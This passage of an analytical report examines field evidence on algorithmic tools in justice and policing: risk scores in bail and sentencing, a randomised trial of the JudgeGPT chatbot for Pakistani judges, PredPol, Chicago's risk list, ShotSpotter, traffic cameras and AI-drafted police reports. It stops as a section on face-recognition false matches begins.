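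Risk scores also lower the standard of proof. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a future offender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. In the formula for the threshold of conviction, a ratio of 2.6 gives a cut-off of 28%, and a ratio of 15 gives about 6%. A court that accepted the lower ratio would impose extra restrictions on people who had a 72% chance of never being arrested again, although it would have had to be about 91% sure of their guilt to convict them of the original offence. Some people will accept that for a night in jail before a hearing, but it is much harder to accept for years in prison. In Loomis's case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court refused to let COMPAS scores determine the length of a sentence.

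Even a judge who cared only about preventing crime would need more than the score to choose a sentence. A judge who knows that a defendant has a 60% risk of a new arrest still does not know whether prison would lower that risk, leave it unchanged, or raise it because the person would lose a job and a home. The validation studies count arrests after release, but they do not compare outcomes for similar people given different sentences.

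## Field studies of judges who are given algorithmic advice

A risk score affects a defendant only if it changes what the judge does. The judge may have made the same decision without the score, may override it, or may follow it for some defendants and not for others. The effect of a legal research or drafting tool also depends on how the judge uses the time it saves. A judge who finishes an order an hour early could decide another case, think longer about the current one, or finish work early.

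Suppose a judge and a program each decide the same 1,000 bail cases, and the judge gets 700 right and the program 750. They disagree in 250 cases. The only options are release and detention, so either the judge or the program is right in each of those cases. The program is right in 150 of them and the judge in 100. The table shows what happens if the judge sees the program's answers and adopts them in some of the cases where they disagreed.

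| Disagreements in which the judge gives way | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 700 |
| All 250 | 750 |
| 125 chosen at random | 725 |
| 125, in all of which the program is right | 825 |
| 125, including all 100 in which the judge was right | 625 |

A judge who defers to the program 125 times can therefore make anywhere from 625 to 825 right decisions, so how often judges follow advice is a poor measure of whether it helps them. In another 150 cases, the judge and the program make the same mistake, so the decision is wrong whether or not the judge defers.

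In laboratory experiments, people do not often defer to an algorithm's advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment in which participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's. In another, participants who saw the algorithm's advice predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the algorithm alone.

### A language model for half of Pakistan's trial judges

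*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), the largest field study, tested a language model rather than a risk score. It took place in Pakistan, which has about 2.26 million pending cases and fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. The researchers worked with the country's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. When a judge asks a question, the system searches 128,292 Pakistani opinions and 943 statutes by keyword and passes the ten best-matching passages to the model. The answer has footnotes that the judge can open to check the sources.

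The trial enrolled 1,559 judges, about half of Pakistan's trial judges, from 118 districts and divided them into three groups. The table shows each group's use of JudgeGPT relative to the control group, which had no access.

| Group | Judges | Course | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access with targeted training | 1,197 | How to use JudgeGPT in court work | 56 | 212 |
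| Access with generic training | 180 | Technology and law in general | 10 | 25 |
| Control, no access | 182 | Technology and law in general | – | – |

The targeted course was six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom, with practical assignments. It taught judges to check citations and warned them that the model could invent cases. Forty weeks after getting access, judges who had taken this course had logged in almost 60 times on average, compared with about 20 times for those with generic training. But the number of monthly JudgeGPT users, out of 1,531 accounts, fell from a peak of 692 in March 2025 to 234 by May 2026.

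The researchers randomly assigned judges to the three arms in two rounds. According to the trial's registered plan, *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), 979 judges volunteered by February 2024, and the researchers randomly chose 487 to start at once and 492 to start in September. In October they randomly divided 580 later volunteers among the three arms. None of the first 979 could end up in the control group, and the later volunteers differed somewhat from them, rating their own legal research skills at about 6.2 out of 10 rather than 6.7.

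In the survey, judges from the first wave were 21 percentage points more likely than the control group to call themselves frequent users of AI. Among the later volunteers, who were assigned to groups purely at random, the difference was only 8 points, and the true difference could easily be zero. The difference in logins between judges given the two kinds of training is probably real, because it is large and appeared soon after they got access.

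### Where the 6.3% comes from

The headline result is that JudgeGPT with targeted training helped courts resolve more cases. Pakistan publishes case counts by district, not by judge, and the latest counts available to the researchers ended in December 2024. The estimate therefore depends on the 487 judges who took the course that spring. In simplified form, Mehmood and colleagues fitted

cases resolved = district's usual level + national change that year + 9,239 × share of judges trained

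where the last term applies only to 2024. In the median district, about 20% of the judges had taken the course. Multiplying 9,239 by 0.20 gives about 1,848 additional cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's 29,200.

A lottery decided which volunteers took the course first, but not how many judges volunteered in each district. If 40% of judges volunteer in one district and 10% in another, a lottery that picks half the volunteers will produce trained shares of about 20% and 5%. Much of the variation in the trained share may therefore reflect enthusiasm, and courts with enthusiastic judges might have been speeding up anyway. Mehmood and colleagues found no significant link between the trained share and districts' earlier caseloads, and little sign that the districts were diverging before 2024. These checks are reassuring, but the result is still weaker than one from a straightforward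 experiment. A better test would compare districts where the same proportion of judges volunteered but the lottery happened to pick more of them in some districts than in others.

The size of the effect is also hard to explain. An average district has about 20 judges, so 20% of them is four, and 1,848 additional cases a year is 462 for each, or about 38.5 a month, the figure reported in Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026). The average judge in the trial decided about 115 cases a month beforehand, so the training would have raised a judge's output by a third. From March to August 2024, when nearly all the accounts belonged to the first group, each account averaged about 27 prompts a month, including those for coursework, so the estimate implies more than one additional case for every prompt. One good answer might speed up several similar cases, and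 trained judges might have passed on what they learned, but a search and drafting tool seems unlikely to have produced such a large increase by itself.

An appendix table is another reason for doubt. It lists the share of judges trained as having a median of 0.2, a mean of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, although a share cannot exceed 1. The mistake may be only in the table, but if the regression used the same values, a few districts could largely determine the result. Two other checks offer some support for the estimate. It stayed positive when the researchers left out one region at a time, and when they replaced the share with the logarithm of the number of trained judges, though the fullest version of the second check fell just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. JudgeGPT may well have helped courts resolve more cases, but the 6.3% estimate is much less certain than its small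 published margin of error implies.

The same uncertainty affects the estimate that the courts saved $38.50 for every dollar spent. That calculation also leaves out the labour needed to build and maintain JudgeGPT and support its users.

It is not clear what judges did differently to resolve more cases. Judges with targeted training reported a similar workload to the control group and about as many hours of legal research and administrative work. They may have done more in the same hours, but the surveys did not measure how long a case took.

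### Whether the Pakistani decisions were right

Mehmood and colleagues used two main measures to check whether speed had harmed quality. One was the number of appeals to other judges within the district courts, which averaged 19.35 per 1,000 resolved cases. In the median district, the training was associated with a fall of about 0.17 per 1,000, or less than 1%, and this estimate was statistically uncertain.

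The appeal rate can stay flat while decisions get worse. Suppose the 1,848 additional cases were simple ones that nobody would appeal. An average district would previously have had about 565 appeals from 29,200 cases. Adding the simple cases would lower the rate to 18.2 per 1,000 if nothing else changed. The estimate implies a rate of 19.18, or about 596 appeals, so appeals from the original caseload would have risen by about 5%. Nobody knows whether the additional cases were simple, but the published rate cannot rule out such a rise.

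Whether a case is appealed also depends on who can afford to appeal, as in the example of the labour court that rewarded its program for avoiding reversals. Reversals would be more informative than appeals, because a second judge would have found a mistake. Mehmood and colleagues could not study reversals yet and expect that it may take several years for the courts to decide enough appeals.

The other measure was the quality of judges' writing. Judges submitted opinions from before and after the training as part of their courses, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini compared pairs by the same judge with their order hidden. It rated the later opinion higher 59% of the time for judges with targeted training and 42% of the time for the control group. The analysis covered only 259 of the 1,559 judges. In a statistical test suited to such a small sample, the effect of access to JudgeGPT on quality was not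 statistically significant (p = 0.19).

Two Pakistani lawyers compared 90 of the pairs as a check. Leaving out ties, they agreed with each other 73% of the time and with GPT-5-mini about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the model judged writing about as consistently as a lawyer would. But the lawyers and the model were given only the opinions, so their comparisons couldn't show whether the judge had believed the wrong witness or left out a document that would have changed the result. A language model may also rate prose higher when another model has polished it, and the share of text that a detector classified as AI-written was 8.5 percentage points higher for the judges with targeted training.

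Measures of length, readability, number of legal citations, and gender or religious bias showed no clear deterioration. None of these measures shows whether a citation supports the judge's point, and Telkom University notes that the researchers did not report how often JudgeGPT invented something. The trial is therefore decent evidence that judges can use a language model without visibly worse writing or many more appeals, but it does not provide the kind of error rate a court would ask an expert witness for.

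In the chat logs, judges asked for information about the law in nearly 60% of prompts. In about a fifth, they had already decided what the text should say and wanted help writing it. In another fifth, they asked the model to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning or write the order with little guidance. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over a family business and asked what should happen to the case. Targeted training led judges to use the model more for summarising and improving text, and less for open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify.

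### Wisconsin's trial of the PSA

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether a risk score improves bail decisions. Imai and colleagues (2023) published the first analysis of it, and Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) published another. The judge saw the defendant's PSA scores and recommendation in a randomly chosen subset of the 1,891 cases. The judge could release the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or demand a small or large amount of cash.

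Randomisation gets round part of the selective labels problem. Call a demand for cash a false positive if the defendant would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody can observe that for a particular defendant. But suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each half of a trial, and let N be the number in each half who would have stayed out of trouble. Without the PSA, the judge gives signature bonds to 520 of them, and with it to 530. The false positives are

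N − 520 without the PSA, and N − 530 with it

The difference is ten fewer false positives, whatever N is. Random assignment makes N about the same in both halves, so researchers can measure the change in errors without knowing how many errors there were.

There was no significant change in the real trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the PSA's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but that false positive and false negative rates were about the same as without the recommendations, across race and gender. Imai and colleagues had found hints that the PSA made decisions milder for women and stricter for men it rated as risky.

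A judge who follows a recommendation 70% of the time would have made many of the same decisions without seeing it, so the 70% figure does not measure how often the recommendation influenced a decision.

The trial was also too small to detect modest benefits. About 30% of defendants had the main outcomes it measured, and each half had roughly 945 cases, so chance alone could produce a difference of about four percentage points. The trial was likely to detect a true effect only if it was about six points or larger. It would probably miss a change of three points, which would affect 300 people in a county with 10,000 defendants a year.

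Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone produced more false positives than the judges did, so the null result is partly a success for human judgment. But the null result also gives the county little reason to pay for the score.

### Kentucky and Virginia

Many places introduced risk scores without an experiment, so researchers compared decisions before and after. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a pretrial risk score and made release without a cash payment the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examines the change using more than a million criminal cases. Judges set bail quite differently at first, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and both changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes before trial also rose.

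The effect on racial gaps depended on the outcome measured. Stevenson found no effect on racial gaps in detention after accounting for different trends across the state. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) looked at the initial bond decision instead and found that the gap between white and Black defendants widened. Judges in counties with more white residents followed the new default more readily. Individual judges were also more likely to override it for a Black defendant with a moderate score than for a similar white defendant. Defendants with the same score can therefore be treated unequally, because judges decide when to follow it.

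Virginia introduced a sentencing score in 2003 to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could keep out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges responded to the score by giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower ones. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and the score's influence declined over time.

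Judges' treatment of age explains much of this. Youth raised an offender's risk score, but judges often gave young offenders lighter sentences than recommended. As with COMPAS, they may have done so because of what they thought young people deserved, not because they misjudged the risk. The pattern by race is harder to defend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that deviations from the recommendations were associated with longer sentences for Black offenders, which may reflect bias.

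Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Fewer people would have gone to prison, sentences would have been shorter, and reoffending would have been slightly higher. They assumed that people in prison would have behaved like released people with the same score, so they may have underestimated the rise in reoffending because of the selective labels problem.

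### Which judges should override

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied overrides directly in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025). The 62 bail judges in the study received cases at random, which let the researchers compare each judge's overrides with what the algorithm would have achieved. The study does not show whether introducing the score changed the number of people in jail, because it did not compare the periods before and after.

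A 2023 version of the paper found that about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better, but they were only about six of the 62 judges, so the explanation for their success is tentative.

The researchers collected details that the algorithm had not used, such as whether the defendant was homeless and what a pretrial officer had recommended. Both the better and the worse judges used information the algorithm lacked. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges were less likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did not predict misconduct particularly well.

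A court might decide to let only the better judges override the algorithm. That would be awkward to administer, and a judge with a lucky year might look skilled. It would be easier to tell all judges which facts had improved past overrides when judges relied on them, and which had not. This would help only with mistakes of prediction, not with disagreements about the purpose of bail or sentencing.

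### How modest the effects are

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that AI advice has had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing so far. This reading is fair, but it depends on which studies one trusts. They cite a review of 22 observational studies in which risk tools were associated with an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration. They call that a small reduction, but in a court that used to jail half of its defendants, it would mean jailing 39%, which is many fewer people.

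More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so their results call for caution. A county that adopts a score may also be changing its bail rules or trying to reduce its jail population, and researchers who compare outcomes before and after can easily mistake the effects of those changes for effects of the score. The Dane County trial avoided this problem and found no significant effects. It deserves more weight than any one of the weaker studies, but it tested only one tool, which was stricter than the judges needed, in one county.

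The review also found no evidence that judges rely too much on risk scores, and in Virginia they relied on the score less over time. These findings may not hold for language models. A judge given a risk score still has to write the order, but a language model can write it, so deferring to the model saves work. Judges in Pakistan already asked for something close to a decision in a fifth of their prompts, even though many of them had taken a course on responsible use.

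### Human review as a safeguard

Agencies often defend an unreliable system by saying that a person makes the final decision. The Dane County study gives this defense some support, since the judges did not adopt the errors of an overly strict score. But these judges had a short list of factors to consider and already decided bail cases without help. A reviewer who could not have done the task alone is less able to catch a system's errors.

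Frequent overrides are not enough to make a system safe. In the example of 1,000 suspects, the system flagged 170 people, 80 guilty and 90 innocent. Suppose a reviewer rejects 30% of the flags, but no more accurately than chance. The reviewer clears 27 innocent people and 24 guilty ones. Of the 119 people still flagged, 63 are innocent, which is 53%, the same share as before the review. The agency could truthfully report that its staff had rejected 51 flags, but the remaining flags would be no better as evidence than they were before.

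Courts often buy these systems to save time, but judges need time to check the output. Suppose an order takes an hour to write unaided. With a language model it takes 20 minutes, plus 30 to read the cited cases and compare the draft with the file. The judge saves 40 minutes by signing the draft unchecked, but only ten by checking it first. If the court counts only resolved cases, it rewards judges for skipping the check. A Pakistani judge told a reporter that JudgeGPT could reduce ten pages of precedent to the crux in seconds. That helps someone with more than 1,000 cases, but a judge who reads only the summary will not notice what it left out.

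The same reasoning applies to human sign-off on AI-drafted arbitration awards. Anyone who relies on this safeguard should have to show how many of the system's errors reviewers catch and how many of its correct answers they overturn. A court could measure both by mixing closed cases with known mistakes into reviewers' ordinary work, under the usual time pressure. It would have to test each reviewer, because Angelova and colleagues found large differences between judges.

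## Observed results of automated tools in policing

A judge who doubts a risk score can check it against the case file, but an officer sent by a program to a city block or a reported gunshot knows little more than the location. Researchers can compare these policing tools' output with what happened afterwards. However, much of their data on what happened comes from the police forces that used the tools, and the tools' vendors ran some of the best-known tests.

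### Patrol software in Los Angeles

PredPol, the patrol program discussed earlier for its feedback loops, divides a city into small squares and estimates how often crimes occur in each. The estimated rate in square n at time t is

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μₙ is the square's long-run rate, and the sum adds a temporary increase for each earlier crime there, at time tᵢ. The method comes from the study of earthquake aftershocks. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω is how quickly the effect fades. With invented values of θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1 per day, a burglary would add 0.02 crimes a day to the rate at first and half as much a week later.

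*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of the program in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Of the seven researchers, two had co-founded PredPol, three sat on its advisory board, and the other two worked for police forces in the study. Every day, the program and a crime analyst each predicted which map squares would have burglaries and car crime, usually marking 20 per shift. Officers received one of the two maps at random and could not tell which. The trial covered 510 days.

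The program predicted crime better than the analysts. In one division, on days when officers did not have the program's map, the squares it selected contained 4.7% of the crimes, compared with 2.1% for the analyst's squares. In two English districts, the program predicted 1.4 and 1.7 times as many crimes as the analyst.

However, the analysts were not hard to beat. Marking the squares with the most crimes in the previous week would have caught 2.9% of crimes in the Los Angeles division, more than the analyst did. The program's squares also changed slowly. On average, 97% were the same the next day and 62% were the same a month later. Much of the program's advantage may therefore have come from marking blocks that have crime all year round, which a police force could identify by counting last year's reports. The trial did not compare the program with a map based on such counts.

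Mohler and colleagues also reported that patrols using the program reduced crime by 7.4%. This figure does not compare the program's days with the analysts' days. It comes from fitting

crimes per day = division's usual level + β × minutes officers spent in the marked squares

On the program's days, β was −0.00098, or about one fewer crime for every 1,000 minutes of patrol. At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, or 7.4% of the number expected if officers never visited the squares. On the analysts' days, β was −0.00047, not statistically distinguishable from zero. But the difference between the two slopes (0.00051) is smaller than its standard error (about 0.00067), so the trial does not show that the program's patrols prevented more crime than the analysts' patrols.

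No one randomised how long officers spent in the squares. They went when they had time, and they have less time on days with a lot of crime, so more patrolling would coincide with less crime even if it had no effect. The researchers did randomise whether officers got the program's map or the analyst's each day, and the choice made little visible difference. The Foothill division had 346 crimes on the 62 days with the program's map and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. With so few days, chance alone could produce a gap of about 15%, so a useful effect remains possible.

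CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's catalogue of crime-prevention programmes, rates the software "Promising" based on this trial alone. It wrongly describes the 7.4% as a reduction compared with the analysts' patrols.

### The same software in Plainfield

The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions that PredPol (renamed Geolitica in 2021) made for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes reported there in 2018. A patrol that prevents a crime makes a correct prediction look wrong. Plainfield's police had bought the software but hardly ever used it, so few predictions had coincided with a patrol, and the journalists left those out.

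The software's predictions matched a reported crime 0.6% of the time for robbery or aggravated assault and 0.1% of the time for burglary. These rates are low partly because the software made so many predictions. It issued 80 a day in a city that had only 336 crimes of the relevant types in 297 days. Even if one prediction had matched each of those crimes, only 1.4% of the predictions would have been right.

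The Los Angeles researchers instead reported the share of crimes that the software predicted. Calculating both measures for both places makes the results look much more alike.

| | Los Angeles (Southwest division) | Plainfield |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes that the software predicted | 4.7% | 10% |
| Predictions followed by a matching crime | about 1% | 0.6% (robbery and assault), 0.1% (burglary) |

The software therefore performed about as well in its well-known success as in its well-known failure. Neither measure shows whether a police chief should buy it, which would require comparing its predictions with the same number of squares chosen by someone who knows the city. The Markup judged the predictions slightly better than throwing darts at a map. It also quoted a thesis by the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, a former customer, whose officers believed they could make similar predictions from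 experience. They may well have been right, since the Los Angeles squares hardly moved from one day to the next.

The Plainfield test could count only reported crimes. According to a federal survey, only 41% of victims of violent crime told the police, so some predictions that looked wrong may have been right. By the time The Markup published its analysis, Geolitica was planning to close and the Los Angeles police had dropped the software.

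### Chicago's list of people at risk

Chicago's police tried to predict who was at high risk of becoming a homicide victim, rather than where crime would happen. In March 2013, they listed 426 people whom a program and police intelligence had identified as high risk. The program counted each person's links to past homicide victims. A person had a link if police had once arrested them together with someone who was later killed, or with an associate of that victim.

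*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, evaluated this first version by comparing people on the list with people who had similar ages, arrest histories and links but had been left off. Over the next year, people on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, but that estimate is based on nine arrested people, and the true ratio could plausibly be between about 1.2 and 6.7.

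The researchers found no convincing evidence that the list had caused more shootings. The police offered another explanation, saying that after a shooting they looked through the list for suspects, although it was built to find future victims. This may have helped solve crimes, but being on the list made an arrest more likely, so the arrests can't confirm that the program had identified dangerous people.

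People on the list were 233 times as likely to be killed as the average Chicagoan, but only three of the 426 were killed that year, out of 405 homicide victims in the city. Police commanders had no clear instructions about what to do for the people on their lists, and nobody mentioned the list in more than two-thirds of the management presentations the researchers observed. The pilot is therefore weak evidence about whether a well-designed intervention could have saved lives.

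The Chicago Police Department (2016) replied that the findings were out of date because it now used version 5, which it said was more than three times as accurate. It also said that repeated evaluations had shown the model to be very accurate. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that neither the department nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 to 5. A police force can always dismiss researchers' results in this way if it replaces its software faster than they can publish.

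By July 2018 the program had given scores to 399,412 people, and nobody had updated the scores for almost two years. An arrest could raise a person's score even if a court later acquitted them, while a gunshot victim who had never been arrested had no score. One district commander guessed that about 95% of people with scores were gang members or associates. In the department's data, 16.3% were confirmed gang members. The police shut the program down in November 2019.

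### What a gunshot alert proves

ShotSpotter uses microphones placed around a city to detect gunfire. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if a bang reaches one sensor half a second before another, its source is 170 metres closer to the first. Several such comparisons give a location. An employee of SoundThinking, the company formerly called ShotSpotter, then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. Supporters say the system reveals gunfire that nobody reports and gets officers to victims sooner.

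The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined 50,176 alerts that police answered between January 2020 and May 2021. Police had recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them and found evidence of a gun-related crime in 4,556 of those (10.9%). The report's widely quoted figure of 9.1% is the share of all alerts, including those with no recorded outcome.

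The company said that its system was 97% accurate, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021). This does not contradict the Chicago count, because police may find no evidence of a real shooting if the shooter leaves with the casings before anyone arrives. If 970 of 1,000 alerts are real gunfire and police find a victim, a gun or shell casings after 11% of real shootings, they will find evidence after about 107 alerts. If only 500 of the alerts are real but police find evidence after 21% of real shootings, they will find it after 105. The Chicago count therefore cannot be used to distinguish between these two systems.

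SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* argues that an alert is itself digital evidence that someone fired a gun. An alert may be evidence in a trial if the system is reliable, but the argument cannot show that it is. To find out, testers would have to fire guns and set off fireworks at times and places unknown to the company, then see which ones produced alerts. A court that has to decide whether a shot came from a particular street needs the results of such a test. Chicago had agreed to spend $33 million over three years on its contract, and a city deciding whether to renew such a contract also needs to know how often alerts lead police to a victim or a gun.

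### How New York's contract measured success

New York's contract required ShotSpotter to score at least 90% on a formula that New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* sets out:

alerts / (alerts + shootings the system missed + shootings it wrongly dismissed)

The formula counts false alerts as successes. In Manhattan in February 2022, the system issued 105 alerts and missed or dismissed 30 shootings, for a score of 78%. Another 165 false alerts would have raised the score to 90%. The audit does not say that the company inflated its alert count, but the contract would have rewarded it for doing so.

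The formula also counts every alert, whether or not police find anything, but counts a missed shooting only if police confirm it some other way. In the months the auditors sampled, police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts citywide. If they had confirmed 20% of Manhattan's alerts that February, the system would have caught 21 of 51 confirmed shootings, or 41%.

In June 2023, officers confirmed 122 of 940 alerts and spent about 427 hours on the others. The police department objected that investigators might confirm some shootings later, but it kept no record of how many. It also said that alerts helped officers reach victims faster. The auditors found that officers arrived 1 minute 38 seconds sooner after alerts than after emergency calls about outdoor gunfire, much less than the five minutes that public data suggested. *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*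 reports that the New York City Comptroller's office refused to register a contract extension, mainly because it believed the extension broke procurement rules.

### Faster to gunfire, slower to other calls

Estimates of how much time ShotSpotter saves depend on how arrival times are recorded. According to a Chicago police report obtained by South Side Weekly, officers reached ShotSpotter alerts more than two minutes faster than emergency calls, based on arrival times the officers logged themselves. Researchers at Northeastern University used GPS records from patrol cars and found a difference of only about ten seconds.

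The Northeastern research also covered Kansas City. The National Institute of Justice's *I Studied ShotSpotter in Chicago and Kansas City* reports that the research found no increase in police enforcement compared with emergency calls, which counts against the fear that alerts lead to many more arrests. The Chicago Justice Project's *What does the science say about ShotSpotter* (2024) reports that police located more victims and recovered more evidence, but that the system did not reduce gun crime or lead to more convictions for it.

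Answering alerts takes officers away from other work. Chicago's 50,176 alerts came to about 97 a day. If each occupied two officers for half an hour, they would take up 97 officer-hours a day, or about twelve eight-hour shifts. *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2024) estimated the system's effects from its introduction in different districts at different times. Once a district had it, dispatchers took 23% longer to send officers to emergency calls, and officers arrived 13% later. Arrests also became less likely.

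Chicago switched the system off in September 2024. In areas that used to have sensors, police then reached the most urgent calls 4.2 minutes faster on average, according to UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After ShotSpotter*. Response times elsewhere in the city improved by about half as much, so at most around two minutes of the gain can be due to the shutdown. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* objects that the project published no description of its methods and did not adjust for the seasons. Comparing areas within the city accounts for seasonal changes that affect them all equally, but it would not account for a larger winter drop in emergency calls where the sensors used to be.

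Topper and Ferrazares' estimate is the stronger evidence because it draws on many separate start dates. The 2026 comparison adds some support, because response times moved in the opposite direction when the system was removed. The comparison has not settled the political dispute. Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026) describes council members preparing to challenge the findings and complaining that the mayor still had not replaced the system after two years.

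### Traffic cameras

Speed and red-light cameras have enforced the law automatically for decades. They record the offence itself, so drivers can avoid tickets by obeying the law. Chen and Sigstad found that verdicts based on predicted guilt lack this incentive to obey the law.

The results for speed cameras are encouraging. *Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths* (Wilson, Willis and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 35 studies, and all of those that measured crashes found fewer near the cameras. Most of the studies were of moderate quality at best, and many had to account for cities choosing sites where crashes had recently been high. Suppose a junction averages ten crashes a year but has 16 in an unlucky year, and the city responds by installing a camera. The next year will probably bring about ten crashes even if the camera does nothing, but a simple before-and-after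 comparison will make it look as though the camera cut crashes by 38%.

*Criminal Deterrence When There Are Offsetting Risks* (Gallagher and Fisher, 2020) largely avoided this problem by studying the removal of cameras. Voters in Houston, Texas, ended the city's red-light camera programme in a 2010 referendum, so the timing of the removal did not depend on recent crash numbers at particular junctions. The study found that the cameras had changed the kinds of crashes but found no evidence that they had reduced the total number of crashes or injuries. Even cameras that detect every violation correctly may not make roads safer, because drivers who fear a ticket brake harder at yellow lights, which prevents some collisions with crossing traffic but can cause others from behind.

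Cities can also create offences through the timing of the lights. A driver travelling at speed v, who takes t seconds to react and brakes at rate a, needs a yellow light lasting at least

t + v/(2a)

A driver travelling at 20 metres a second (about 45 miles an hour), with a one-second reaction time and braking of 3 metres per second squared, needs a yellow light of 4.3 seconds to be able to either stop normally or reach the line before red. If the yellow lasts only 3.3 seconds, a driver between about 67 and 87 metres from the line when it appears can do neither. Tickets issued to these drivers bring in money but deter nobody, because the drivers had no safe way to obey. The cut-off for issuing a ticket creates a similar conflict between revenue and safety. After changing camera contractors, Chicago began accepting violations where the yellow had lasted slightly less than three seconds, and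 issued tens of thousands of tickets it would previously have rejected.

A contractor paid for each ticket also has an interest in such choices. California bans contracts that pay camera suppliers based on the number of tickets or the revenue from them.

The record of traffic cameras supports automated enforcement where a machine can measure the offence directly and the offence itself causes the harm, as with speeding. The support is much weaker where avoiding a ticket can create another danger, or where the operator controls whether drivers can comply.

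### Police reports drafted by AI

Police departments also use AI to draft reports, as Wroblewski notes. Typically, software transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera, a language model turns the transcript into a narrative, and the officer corrects and signs it. The main selling point is that officers spend less time typing. However, a randomised trial with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, found that the software did not speed up report writing (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024, *No Man's Hand: Artificial Intelligence Does Not Improve Police Report Writing Speed*). The trial covered one department using an early product, and newer models may do better.

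Accuracy in a police report matters more to a defendant than how quickly it was written. When AI drafts a report from audio, the officer has to add what only he or she saw, such as a hand moving towards a pocket. An officer who reads a fluent draft first may also start to remember the event as the draft describes it. Researchers would need the original draft, the signed report and the video to measure how often drafts contain errors and how often officers catch them. Since the start of 2026, California has required police to keep the first draft, which makes such a study possible there.

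### When the tool changes the record

Police reports and alerts are also the raw material for before-and-after comparisons. The number of recorded incidents is

actual incidents × share recorded

and a new tool can change both. Suppose that a city has 1,000 shootings a year and residents report 12% of them, giving 120 records. The city then installs sensors, and the share recorded rises to 60%. Even if the number of shootings fell by half, the records would increase to 300.

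A study cited in the Chicago inspector general's 2021 report found that after St. Louis installed ShotSpotter sensors, residents' calls about gunfire fell by about 30%, while police responses to reported gunfire rose by 80%. Analysts could reach opposite conclusions about whether gunfire had become more common, depending on which of these figures they had. The study found no significant reduction in crime attributable to the sensors.

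A tool is much less likely to distort the counts of some outcomes. Police learn of nearly every killing, with or without sensors. Another study cited in the Chicago report therefore compared gun homicides across 68 large metropolitan counties from 1999 to 2016, and found that ShotSpotter had no significant effect on them. For the same reason, RAND's finding about how many people on Chicago's list were shot or killed is more informative than its finding about how many were arrested.

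Even when crimes are counted reliably, a fall that follows a tool's introduction may have begun earlier. After Chicago started using its list, the city had about four fewer homicides a month than expected, a statistically significant fall. Saunders and colleagues then repeated the calculation with false starting dates. When they moved the start two months earlier, the estimated fall was larger, at about six homicides a month, so the decline had begun before the list was in use.

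If researchers know which way a tool distorts the records, they can sometimes still draw a conclusion from them. Patrol software, for example, tends to raise the share of crime that gets recorded on the blocks it picks. If recorded crime on one of those blocks falls anyway, actual crime has probably fallen by at least as much. A rise could mean more crime or more officers looking for it. With gunshot sensors, a fall in residents' calls is hard to interpret, because people may stop calling once they assume the microphones have heard the shot. A city can get a measure that doesn't depend on calls by collecting hospital records of gunshot wounds, starting a year or two before it switches the sensors on.

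## Case records of people wrongly accused by automated systems

Lawsuits sometimes show how a tool's mistake turns into an accusation against a particular person, because they force police and agencies to hand over their files and answer questions under oath. Average crime rates and response times do not show this. Court records from Detroit follow one face-recognition search from the first photograph to the accused person's jailing. Other court records cover accusations of unemployment fraud in Michigan, the British Post Office's prosecutions of people who ran its branches, and murder cases that relied on a tool called Cybercheck.

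### False matches in a large database

A face-recognition program turns each photograph into a numerical code and measures how similar two codes are. Police submit a picture from the crime, called the probe image, and the program compares it with every photograph in a database. Suppose it wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. In a database of 10 million photographs, one search would then produce

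10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100 false matches

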